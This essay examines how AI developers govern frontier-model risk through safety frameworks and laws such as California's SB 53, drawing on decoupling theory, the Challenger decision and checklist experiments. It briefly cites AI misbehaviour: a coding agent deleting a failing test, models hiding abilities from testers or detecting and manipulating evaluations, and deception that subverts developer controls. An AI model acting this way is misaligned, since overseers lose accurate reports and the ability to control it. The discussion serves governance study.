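# When checklist compliance substitutes for institutional judgment at AI labs

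## Compliance, judgment and how AI labs are governed

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They manage the gravest risks of those models largely through written procedures. The central document is a *safety framework*, a developer's published policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic voluntarily adopted its first in September 2023. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI this way.

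*Control-based compliance* means governing by specified procedures, such as running tests, writing reports and getting signatures, whose completion someone can document and check. Its strengths are that staff know what to do under deadline pressure and outsiders have something to inspect. *Adaptive governance capacity* is an organisation's ability to notice, interpret and act on a problem its procedures did not foresee. A company needs both, and its procedures should inform its judgment, since people can't interpret evidence that was never collected. Problems start with *substitution*, which means treating a completed procedure as the answer to a question it was only meant to help answer.

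Substituting a checklist for judgment differs from breaking the rules. A lab can follow every step without asking whether the model is safe, and missing a step doesn't always make the model less safe. On the page where it logs changes to its framework, Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it found when it reviewed the framework's first year. One round of evaluations finished three days after its three-month deadline, which broke the rule, though the company thought the delay had produced better tests. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation, the techniques that draw out a model's best performance, such as keeping the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step. This second lapse seems to me more serious than it looks on paper, because a model tested without such techniques may score well below its real ability, and its low score would look the same as that of a model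 that really lacks the ability.

*Correction: the last sentence above should begin "This second lapse looks small on paper and is larger in substance".*

Anthropic counted both as shortfalls and judged the risk from each to be minimal. But if the policy's wording had not covered elicitation, the weak tests would have been fully compliant. The testing schedule also did some harm. Anthropic writes in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that testing every three months had pushed teams towards frequent evaluations and away from more thorough testing and better methods, so it lengthened the interval to six months. This loosened the requirement, but it also addressed a real case of procedure crowding out the work it was meant to ensure.

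### Why a novel failure is hard to write a rule for

An *alignment failure* occurs when an AI system pursues aims or takes actions its developers did not intend. These failures can range from mild, such as a coding agent deleting a failing test instead of fixing the bug, to serious, such as a model hiding its abilities from the people testing it. A failure is *novel* if no existing test or rule describes it.

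Anthropic's policy covers a familiar danger, models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Specialists can list the steps such a person would struggle with and test whether a model helps with them. Nobody has such a list for a novel alignment failure. The model being tested may also interfere with the test. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always meet its own standard on misalignment, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

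A developer can still reason about failures it has not seen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, separates known from unknown misalignment and calls severe, pervasive misalignment of the unknown kind "very unlikely". It gives four lines of argument: experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, the training processes behind the current models, and an alignment assessment. Two of the four support only "somewhat unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the company considers catastrophic harm from it only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. No pass mark could replace this reasoning, but its value depends on whether its readers are willing to reject it.

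### How a lab decides on a release

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, shows how the parts fit together. It starts from *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability that trigger further safeguards or review. There are four:

- help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- help with novel ones
- misaligned systems in high-stakes settings
- automation of research and development, above all in AI itself

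The last threshold is the most precisely worded, but applying it still takes judgment. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is a plausible main cause. Anthropic revised this wording in April and again in July, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, under an older version, it had already written that ruling out the threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

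Staff then test the model's capabilities and behaviour. The policy does not specify which evaluations they must run. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards against known weapons risks at least as strong as they are now. These include classifiers that screen dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass the classifiers, and security measures. Anthropic releases the model with a *system card*, the report on its tests and safeguards. In a separate *Risk Report*, due every three to six months, the company states how much risk its models pose as a whole and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, it must analyse that model's risks without waiting for the next report.

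Internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with power to elect directors, receive the report and the internal criticism after that decision. Their approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The board also approves changes to the policy.

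So the policy does require two named executives to answer the substantive question in writing, with their critics' comments attached, but the checks on their answer are more limited. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic kept to its main procedural commitments, a review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". External review of the reasoning is compulsory only under narrow conditions, although the Trust can ask for it. Staff have a protected channel for reporting noncompliance with the policy. An employee who thinks the model is dangerous even though everyone followed the policy has no obvious breach to report there, and would have to rely on the internal feedback round.

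It would be unfair to call this a checklist, however, because Anthropic has moved away from fixed lists of controls for future models, which it found "overly rigid", and towards asking what argument a developer should be able to make. That resembles a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The change also made Anthropic's commitments less firm. Earlier versions of its policy relied on *if-then commitments*, promises that if a model reached a given capability, stated safeguards would be in place or work would stop. The current version keeps its most ambitious standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to meet alone. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company will not follow,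 but noted that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

Anthropic's safety goals are a clear example of self-reporting. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete in October, ahead of schedule. To the company's credit, the target was concrete and the comparison used real bounty results, but Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had been met.

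Discretion can also favour caution. The policy leaves the company free to pause in cases the policy's text does not list. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 chief executive Dario Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

### What the law requires

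California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *California SB 53* (2025), the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and internal use of models. The developer must review the framework yearly and, after any material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. For each new model, it must publish a report, which can be a system card, summarising the risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of risks from internal use.

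These duties set the procedure and leave most of the substance to the company. A framework must cover how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before deployment, but the law doesn't define "adequate" or say what level of risk is too high. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer violates its own framework, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt. For the smallest company in this tier, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The penalty also gives developers an incentive to promise less, because a framework with fewer commitments is harder to violate. A developer's best-known document may not be the binding one. Anthropic, for example, states that it handles SB 53's specific requirements in separate compliance frameworks.

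Incident reporting rules can miss new kinds of incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that openly took unauthorised actions and harmed nobody would probably fall outside the definition, even though it might be the early warning a regulator would want. The whistleblower provisions are broader, because they protect staff responsible for managing these risks who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken a rule.

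New York's RAISE Act follows the same design. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill in the New York State Assembly (2026) requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles nearly the same ten matters. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and creates an office that can write further rules on reporting and publication, which could make the law more demanding without new legislation. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers, according to KPMG. These compliance audits add a stronger check on whether a company followed its procedures.

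Of the three regimes, the European Union's comes closest to requiring adaptive governance capacity. Its Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and must show compliance by other adequate means. Signatories have to assess four risks, including loss of control. Evaluators should get enough access, staff and computing power, and the Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days before release. Incident reports must analyse root causes. Signatories must also allow staff to challenge risk decisions, keep risk managers independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. However, the Code relies heavily on the terms "adequate" and "appropriate",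 and what they require in practice depends on how the European Commission uses its enforcement powers, which were due to begin in August 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025 for signatories; enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
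| Outside evaluation | Company describes its approach | Company describes its approach in detail | Required for new frontier models, unless "similarly safe or safer" |

There is a serious case for leaving the substance to companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. On this view, companies design the safeguards because they hold most of the expertise, and government checks their claims. The argument is good as long as government checks the claims about risk as well as the paperwork. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks must be.

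Congress may yet change the arrangement, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Under a duty of care, a company would be judged on whether it had acted carefully enough. Proof that it had followed its own framework would not settle the matter, although courts often accept compliance with recognised standards as evidence of care.

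## Theories of why procedure displaces judgment

Courts, investors, regulators and an organisation's own managers all accept a followed procedure as evidence of care. In 1940 the American sociologist Robert Merton described officials who had come to treat obeying the rules as an end in itself, and traced this largely to how bureaucracies train and reward people. Later theories attribute the reliance on procedure to what outsiders reward, what auditors can check, how judges read the law and how an organisation divides up its knowledge. These theories imply different remedies, so the right remedy for a given lab depends on which theory applies to it.

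### Procedures adopted for their appearance

Earlier fieldwork had found that organisations often break their own rules and fail to carry out their own decisions. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) ask why formal organisation keeps spreading if its rules don't reliably coordinate the work.

Laws, professions and public opinion set expectations about what a responsible organisation should have, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan call these prescriptions myths because people assume they are useful without checking. Adopting them gives an organisation legitimacy, which brings money, staff and protection from blame. An organisation that leaves them out looks negligent. A No Smoking sign helps a building's owner avoid looking negligent whether or not anyone enforces it. Economic forecasts that nobody reads can reassure investors, and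 if a plan fails, managers can cite the forecasts as proof that they acted prudently.

The rules an organisation adopts are general, so they may not fit a particular case. A standard medical treatment, for example, may make little sense for a given patient. Rules from different sources may also contradict each other. The organisation could refuse the rules, shut itself off from outsiders, admit that its structure doesn't work or promise reform, but Meyer and Rowan think each of these endangers its support. The stable solution is *decoupling*, a gap between the formal structure an organisation displays and what it does. (Later writers extended the word to the gap between what an organisation does and the result it intends.) Managers hand the work to professionals and stop looking closely. They describe goals in terms of activity, so that "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients", and they play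 down data on results. Everyone assumes that everyone else is competent and acting in good faith. Inspection threatens that assumption, so the organisation keeps it rare or turns it into a ceremony. Accreditors, trustees and government agencies often go along, because accepting credentials at face value is easier and more predictable than checking.

Decoupling practice from policy does not require fraud. Staff who believe in the organisation often work hard behind the scenes to get good results. A researcher who ignores an outdated test protocol and runs a better test is also decoupling. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall.

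The theory applies most strongly where outsiders can't easily judge the output. Meyer and Rowan describe a range from producers whose goods buyers can inspect to organisations that depend on outsiders' confidence, with schools and research and development units towards the latter end. An AI lab seems to belong at both ends, because customers find out quickly whether a model writes working code but have no comparable way to see how close it came to causing a catastrophe. The theory would therefore predict more decoupling in a lab's safety work than in its product work, along with considerable effort to display confidence.

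The 1977 paper offers propositions and suggests tests for them, but has no data of its own. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) later studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. It found that companies under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons, and that some of the gaps emerged without anyone intending them. A gap between a lab's policy and its practice therefore doesn't establish that the lab meant to deceive anyone.

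### Full compliance, uncertain results

Outside pressure can close the gap between policy and practice. A regulator who demands records and sends inspectors makes it harder for a company to publish a policy and ignore it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that growing demands for accountability have had this effect, and that a different gap, *means–ends decoupling*, has become more common and more consequential. In this kind of gap, people carry out the policy, but nobody knows whether doing so achieves the goal.

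When an organisation accepts responsibility for something hard to measure, such as staff morale or environmental protection, outsiders ask for proof. Since the organisation can't measure the goal well, it measures the activities that are supposed to lead there, and then needs people to run those activities and others to monitor them. Bromley and Powell expect such an organisation to grow more complex internally, reform itself constantly and let resources drift away from its core goal. Anthropic's old three-monthly testing schedule looks like a small case of that drift.

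This form of decoupling ought to worry an AI lab more. Suppose a lab promises to test each model for dangerous biological knowledge, and does so every time, keeping good records. An inspector who compares the promise with the records will find nothing wrong. But whether a low score means the model is safe depends on how well the test predicts what determined users could get out of the model, which the inspector hasn't checked.

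Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, came to a similar concern by studying auditing. In work published from 1994 onwards, he argued that Britain was becoming an "audit society". Governments and investors wanted assurance about hospitals, universities and companies that were too complex for an outsider to examine directly. Auditors therefore examined each organisation's own controls, checking whether it had procedures, whether someone was responsible for them and whether they left records. Power called this "the control of control". Organisations learned to produce what auditors could verify, and activities that left no records lost standing. In some places auditing generated separate paperwork with little effect on the work, while in others it changed how professionals understood their jobs. When something went wrong despite the audits, the usual response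 was to ask for more auditing, partly because nobody could say how much assurance the earlier audits had given.

Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society*, a critical reading of Power's 1994 paper, grants that the paper's terms became very widely used in the social sciences and in serious journalism. But admirers of Power's thesis tend to overlook how hard it is to test. Calm years can be read as showing that auditing comforts people, and scandals as showing that auditing fails. Power later took a milder position in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), which still describes the audit trail as a practice that reproduces and expands itself, but adds that accounting and auditing "may be value-enhancing". Someone who has to record a decision may think harder before making it.

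For labs, the audit thesis applies most directly to what an outside reviewer checks. A reviewer who confirms that the right executives signed a risk report has checked a control. To check the activity itself, the reviewer would have to test the model or examine the reasoning behind the report, and be free to say that the report is wrong.

### How companies come to define compliance

Meyer and Rowan noticed that powerful organisations obey the rules around them but also try to turn their own procedures into rules for everyone, as car makers did by influencing the legal standards for a satisfactory car. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory of how this happens in law, called *legal endogeneity*, in which the meaning of a law comes partly from the organisations it governs.

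American employment law shows how procedure can displace judgment. Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964 but said little about what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with visible measures such as grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal evaluations. Personnel managers and lawyers presented these as legal requirements. As more companies adopted them, they came to look like compliance itself, and judges began to treat them as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly. The Supreme Court made part of this explicit in 1998, in *Faragher* and *Ellerth*. An employer can escape liability for some harassment by supervisors if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct it and the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures on offer.

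*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to company structures, and eventually inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of those structures. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little clout and when the legal theory required them to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly.

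This is better evidence than most of the literature on decoupling has, but it shows what judges did, not how employers treated people. A judge is right to give weight to a grievance procedure if companies with such procedures discriminate less. The judge errs by stopping there when the record contains evidence of discrimination, and Edelman and colleagues argue that this is where deference weakens the law. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a sympathetic response, accepts that managers' versions of compliance don't always harm equality at work, but argues that market pressures and legal habits typically make them harmful.

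AI safety law has the features described in the theory of legal endogeneity. California's law leaves "adequacy" undefined, adequacy is hard to observe from outside, and the companies have the best-paid experts on it. The frameworks also began as voluntary company policies before legislators made them compulsory. That history doesn't by itself show legal endogeneity, since a legislature short of expertise may sensibly copy existing practices. Legal endogeneity would show up later, if regulators or courts started to treat having a framework, or having one like everybody else's, as enough to show that a company had been careful.

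### NASA's decision to launch Challenger

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had a clear structure for making decisions and had consistently followed it, according to *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, for which Columbia Magazine interviewed her on the fortieth anniversary. She had expected to find that managers broke the rules to keep to a schedule.

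Vaughan's explanation has two main parts. The first is the *normalisation of deviance*. Engineers had no live readings from the O-rings, so they learned about damage only when a shuttle came back. They then worked out what had gone wrong, made a fix and flew again. Each safe return seemed to confirm the fix, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Engineers gradually came to expect damage that would have alarmed them at the outset, and each step in that change had a documented reason.

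The second part is *structural secrecy*, which involves no conspiracy. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes it as a routine consequence of specialisation, which keeps any one part of an organisation from seeing the sum of its own deviations. According to a US health agency's summary of *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996), knowledge sat in silos and people explained away unwelcome test results. Vaughan writes that structural secrecy and a "culture of production" caused the work group's culture to persist.

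The day before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F but did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. Thiokol's own managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. This can be read as procedure defeating judgment, since the engineers had a well-founded worry and the review process required numbers. The process also put the burden of proof on the engineers, who had to show that the launch was dangerous, while nobody had to show that it was safe at that temperature.

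Seventeen years later NASA lost Columbia after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. According to Columbia Magazine, the investigation board, which Vaughan joined, echoed the earlier findings. In a new preface, Vaughan treats the two decisions as products of a similar process. Two accidents at one agency can't show how common the pattern is, because a researcher who starts from disasters misses the organisations that accepted similar anomalies and turned out to be right. Research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, instead studies groups with few accidents.

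### The case for rules

Relying on expert judgment has its own risk, because experts can reason toward the answer they want. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people look for reasons to support the conclusion they favour, test those reasons less severely than the reasons against it, and usually adopt the conclusion only if they can build a respectable-looking case. They feel objective throughout. Release decisions at AI labs are very prone to this, because the evidence is ambiguous, the people interpreting it own shares in the company, and a competitor may launch soon.

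If a lab states before testing what score would stop a release, an executive who wants to go ahead anyway must break the rule or change it in view of colleagues. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), observes that companies resist codified triggers because they limit managers' discretion, which may prove valuable under competitive pressure. Losing that discretion is a real drawback, but it is also why an outsider might want the trigger.

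The same argument applies to Challenger. The engineers' figure of 53°F came from earlier flights. If NASA had already had a firm rule against launching in colder weather than it had experience with, nobody would have needed to win an argument the night before the launch. But a written rule might not have been enough, because rules restrain motivated reasoning only if waiving them is difficult or at least embarrassing. The presidential commission on the accident found that NASA had placed a formal launch constraint on the O-ring problem in 1985, and that the manager in charge then waived it flight after flight.

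Discretion is also hard for outsiders to check. An inspector can establish whether a lab ran a test and what the result was, but has no similar way to tell whether five people in a meeting thought hard about it. A lab that can't verify its rivals' caution also has less reason to be cautious itself. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute jointly to avoid a catastrophe. When players were uncertain where the danger point lay, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed. Published triggers can reduce uncertainty about what other labs will do when they reach the danger point, though they can't remove uncertainty about where it lies.

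Procedures may also displace judgment because they preserve lessons that would otherwise be lost when experts leave. The pre-flight checklist spread after a prototype Boeing bomber crashed in 1935 because its crew had left the controls locked. Pilots who have never heard of that crash still benefit from the list. AI labs are young, fast-growing companies whose staff change jobs often, so they can easily lose their experts' judgment.

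Law and economics weighs these advantages against their costs by comparing rules with standards. A *rule* fixes the content of a legal duty in advance, like a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A *standard*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves someone to decide the content afterwards. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow showed in 1992 that the choice depends heavily on how often the situation comes up, because rules cost more to write but less to apply and to predict. If a rule costs F more to write than a standard and saves c per case, it is cheaper overall once there are more than F/c cases. But a rule can fit individual cases badly, as when the same speed limit is too strict on an empty road and too lax in fog.

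An unforeseen alignment failure is about the worst case for a rule, since it may happen only once. But labs decide whether to release models many times a year. A lab can therefore have firm rules about who decides, what they must read and who may object, while using a standard to judge whether the model is safe.

Regulators face the same choice when they decide how to control risks that companies create. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer wrote in 2003 that a government can prescribe the technology a company uses, limit the harm that results, or require the company to make its own plan for the risk, which they called management-based regulation. Prescribing technology works when companies are alike, and limits on harm work when the government can measure the harm. Drawing on food safety, chemical accidents and toxic pollution, Coglianese and Lazer thought that requiring plans could do better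 than either when companies differ and harm is hard to measure. Frontier AI companies differ from one another, and the harm their systems could cause is hard to measure.

They thought planning needs oversight, because a company's private interest in avoiding harm may be weaker than the public's. Such a company can write a plan that satisfies the inspector and does little else. The government must be able to tell a serious plan from one written only to pass inspection, and this takes some of the expertise it lacked when it decided to require plans. If it can't tell them apart, we should expect legal endogeneity.

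Defenders of rules can also reply that a plan can cover events that have never happened. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which labs, cloud providers and government agencies would file their responses to imagined scenarios in advance, stating what would trigger action and what resources they would commit. They might post bonds that they would forfeit if a trigger occurred and they did nothing. The registry would considerably lengthen the list of foreseen failures, but it would cover only the scenarios that an independent panel had thought of.

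### An illustrative calculation

Much of this disagreement is about how many important failures the checklist covers and how it affects people's attention. Some invented numbers can illustrate how both matter.

Let k be the share of serious failures that a lab's checklist covers. Without a checklist, reviewers catch 60% of the failures that would have been on it and 40% of the rest. With one, they catch 90% of listed failures and 10% of unlisted ones. Total detection is then

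- without the checklist: 0.6k + 0.4(1 − k) = 0.4 + 0.2k
- with the checklist: 0.9k + 0.1(1 − k) = 0.1 + 0.8k

| Share of failures on the list (k) | Caught without checklist | Caught with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 56% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 46% | 34% |

Let k be the share of failures that are on the checklist. If the checklist raises detection of listed failures by g and lowers detection of unlisted ones by h, it helps when k is above h/(g + h) and does harm when k is below it. Here g and h are both 0.3, so the threshold is 0.5.

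The result depends on h, the assumption that a checklist draws attention away from problems it doesn't mention. If detection of unlisted failures fell only from 40% to 30%, the break-even would drop to k = 0.25, and the checklist would help slightly even at k = 0.3. If detection didn't fall at all, a checklist would help at any k above zero, and the main argument against it would disappear. The claim that reviewers look less hard for unlisted problems needs evidence from people using checklists.

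If an unlisted failure does twice the damage of a listed one, the break-even in the original example rises to two thirds. The value of k also varies within a company. It may be high for help with known weapons, but it is zero by definition for novel alignment failures.

The trade-off also assumes a single group of reviewers. If the lab paid for two groups, one with the checklist and one without, and they missed failures independently, together they would catch 96% of listed failures and 46% of unlisted ones, or 61% of the total at k = 0.3. Colleagues who read the same test results are unlikely to be fully independent, but even partial independence would help.

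### Predictions that separate the theories

Several of the theories can explain the same bad release afterward, so it is useful to ask what each would predict beforehand. They differ in what evidence should appear in a lab's records and in which changes should help.

| Explanation | What to expect at a lab | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Policy–practice decoupling | Staff skip or hollow out steps that the lab reports as complete | Unannounced inspection of the work |
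| Means–ends decoupling | Staff complete every step, and safety doesn't improve | Research on whether the steps predict real failures |
| Audit society | Documentation grows, most of all after a failure | Reviewers who test models and reasoning directly |
| Legal endogeneity | Regulators and courts accept a framework's existence as proof of care | Legal tests that look past the framework |
| Normalised deviance and structural secrecy | Written warnings, each closed with a reason, and limits that creep | One person or team that reads all the exceptions together |
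| Motivated use of discretion | Exceptions cluster near launches and favour release | Limits set in advance that are hard to waive |

Decoupling and structural secrecy predict different omissions in what an organisation reports. Under structural secrecy, people fail to report changes because they didn't notice them, so favourable and unfavourable changes should go missing about equally often. An organisation that is decoupling keeps up a display, and should omit unfavourable changes more often. Zhu draws this distinction to test it on AI developers' safety frameworks.

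Normalised deviance and motivated reasoning are harder to separate, since Vaughan's account of normalised deviance includes pressure to produce. Timing helps somewhat. If motivated reasoning is the cause, a lab's standards should loosen when a launch date or a competitor is close, then tighten again afterwards. If normalisation is the cause, standards should loosen a little after every uneventful release, even in months without such pressure, and the people involved should be able to give sincere technical reasons for each step.

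Means–ends decoupling can look like learning. A lab that constantly revises its procedures may be stuck in the permanent reform that Bromley and Powell describe, or it may be learning. Telling the two apart requires knowing what prompted the revisions, not just how many there were, and whether anyone later checked that the new procedures caught failures the old ones had missed.

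## Experiments on checklists and accountability

The detection calculation was based on the assumption that people with a checklist look less hard for problems it leaves out. Accounting researchers have tested a similar idea on auditors looking for fraud, and in the best-known experiments the auditors did worse with checklists. Medical researchers have mostly counted deaths, complications and infections before and after a hospital adopted a checklist. Surgical teams did better in some hospitals and about the same in others, but these counts show only the net effect and don't separate listed problems from unlisted ones.

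### Auditors looking for fraud

Before auditing a company, auditors judge how likely it is that managers have falsified the accounts. Audit firms give them lists of "red flags", or warning signs of fraud. In 1989 the accounting researcher Karen Pincus had practising auditors assess one case that involved fraud and one that didn't, some with a red-flags questionnaire and some without. The auditors who used the questionnaire considered a wider and more uniform set of warning signs, but in the fraud case they were less likely than the others to recognise the risk of fraud. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* cites her experiment as evidence that checklists can impair auditors' decisions.

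Including an honest company was important because a list that lowered every risk rating would also reduce false alarms about honest companies. An experiment that used only fraudulent companies would reveal the harm of such a list but not this benefit. Pincus found no such benefit, because the questionnaire made little difference to judgments of the honest company.

In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) gave 69 auditors a real fraud case from the files of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The auditors rated the fraud risk and then designed an audit programme, the set of procedures they would carry out. They differed in whether they had a standard risk checklist and whether they had a standard audit programme to start from. Asare and Wright judged the procedures against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated.

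Auditors with the checklist rated the risk lower than those without it, although the company was fraudulent. Auditors with the standard programme designed less effective procedures for this fraud and were no more inclined to consult a fraud specialist. A higher risk rating did not lead auditors to plan better procedures, but it did make them more inclined to consult a specialist. A checklist that lowers the rating may therefore also make auditors less likely to seek a second opinion. The 69 auditors were split among four combinations, with only about 17 in each, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

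The two tools probably did harm in different ways. A standard programme gives auditors a ready-made answer, and they may stop before adding the steps an unusual fraud calls for. This resembles the neglect of unlisted problems. Users of the risk checklist may instead have looked at the alarming signs but given them too little weight. Psychologists call this *dilution*, the tendency of uninformative facts to weaken the effect of informative ones.

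A hypothetical auditor scores each sign from 0 to 10 by how worrying it is, then averages the scores. Without a checklist, she notices four signs and scores them 9, 8, 4 and 3, an average of 6. With a checklist, she also considers sixteen reassuring signs and scores each of them 2. Her average drops to 2.8, though she has learned nothing that explains away the 9 and the 8. A lab could make the same mistake by reporting that a model passed 48 of 50 safety tests.

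More recent work suggests that the format of the aid matters a great deal. In *Testing an Intervention to Improve Audit Inquiry Quality*, auditors who knew of one specific red flag asked better questions than those who didn't. Their questions were more specific and were phrased as if a problem existed. In a doctoral experiment, *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, prompting auditors to link the red flags and their own analysis to what the client's managers were trying to achieve helped them identify more of the relevant fraud risks. Both results suggest that prompts don't necessarily dull judgment. A prompt to consider how the warning signs fit together seems to work better than one that requires a tick beside each.

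Fraud also differs from most things people use checklists for, because the fraudster can learn what auditors check. Asare and Wright concluded that auditors facing a high risk of fraud need more strategic reasoning. The same would apply to people testing a model that can recognise a test and change its behaviour.

### Surgical teams

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Most items concern familiar dangers, such as operating on the wrong site, giving antibiotics too late or leaving a sponge inside the patient. Others prompt the team to talk to each other. Everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon goes over critical and unexpected steps, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise any concerns.

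Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared patients before and after eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania, introduced the checklist. Deaths fell by almost half and complications by about a third. Governments adopted the checklist quickly. Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it, which let Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) study more than 200,000 operations in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

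Both studies compared earlier patients with later ones, so other changes in the hospitals could have affected the results. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial in Norway, which is a stronger design. Five surgical specialties at two hospitals started without the checklist and adopted it one after another in random order. The researchers could therefore check whether care was improving anyway in the specialties that did not have it yet.

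| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues | Haugen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 8 hospitals in 8 countries | 101 hospitals in Ontario | 5 specialties in 2 Norwegian hospitals |
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 | 2,212 and 3,083 |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% | 19.9% to 12.4% |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) |

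The Norwegian paper's headline complication rate of 11.5% covers only the 2,263 operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. The table gives the rate for all operations after the checklist was introduced, which is the fairer test because teams may skip the checklist when a case is urgent or going badly. The two rates imply a complication rate of about 15% in operations where the team left the checklist unfinished or unused. That is also well below the 19.9% rate before the checklist, so completing it can't explain the whole improvement.

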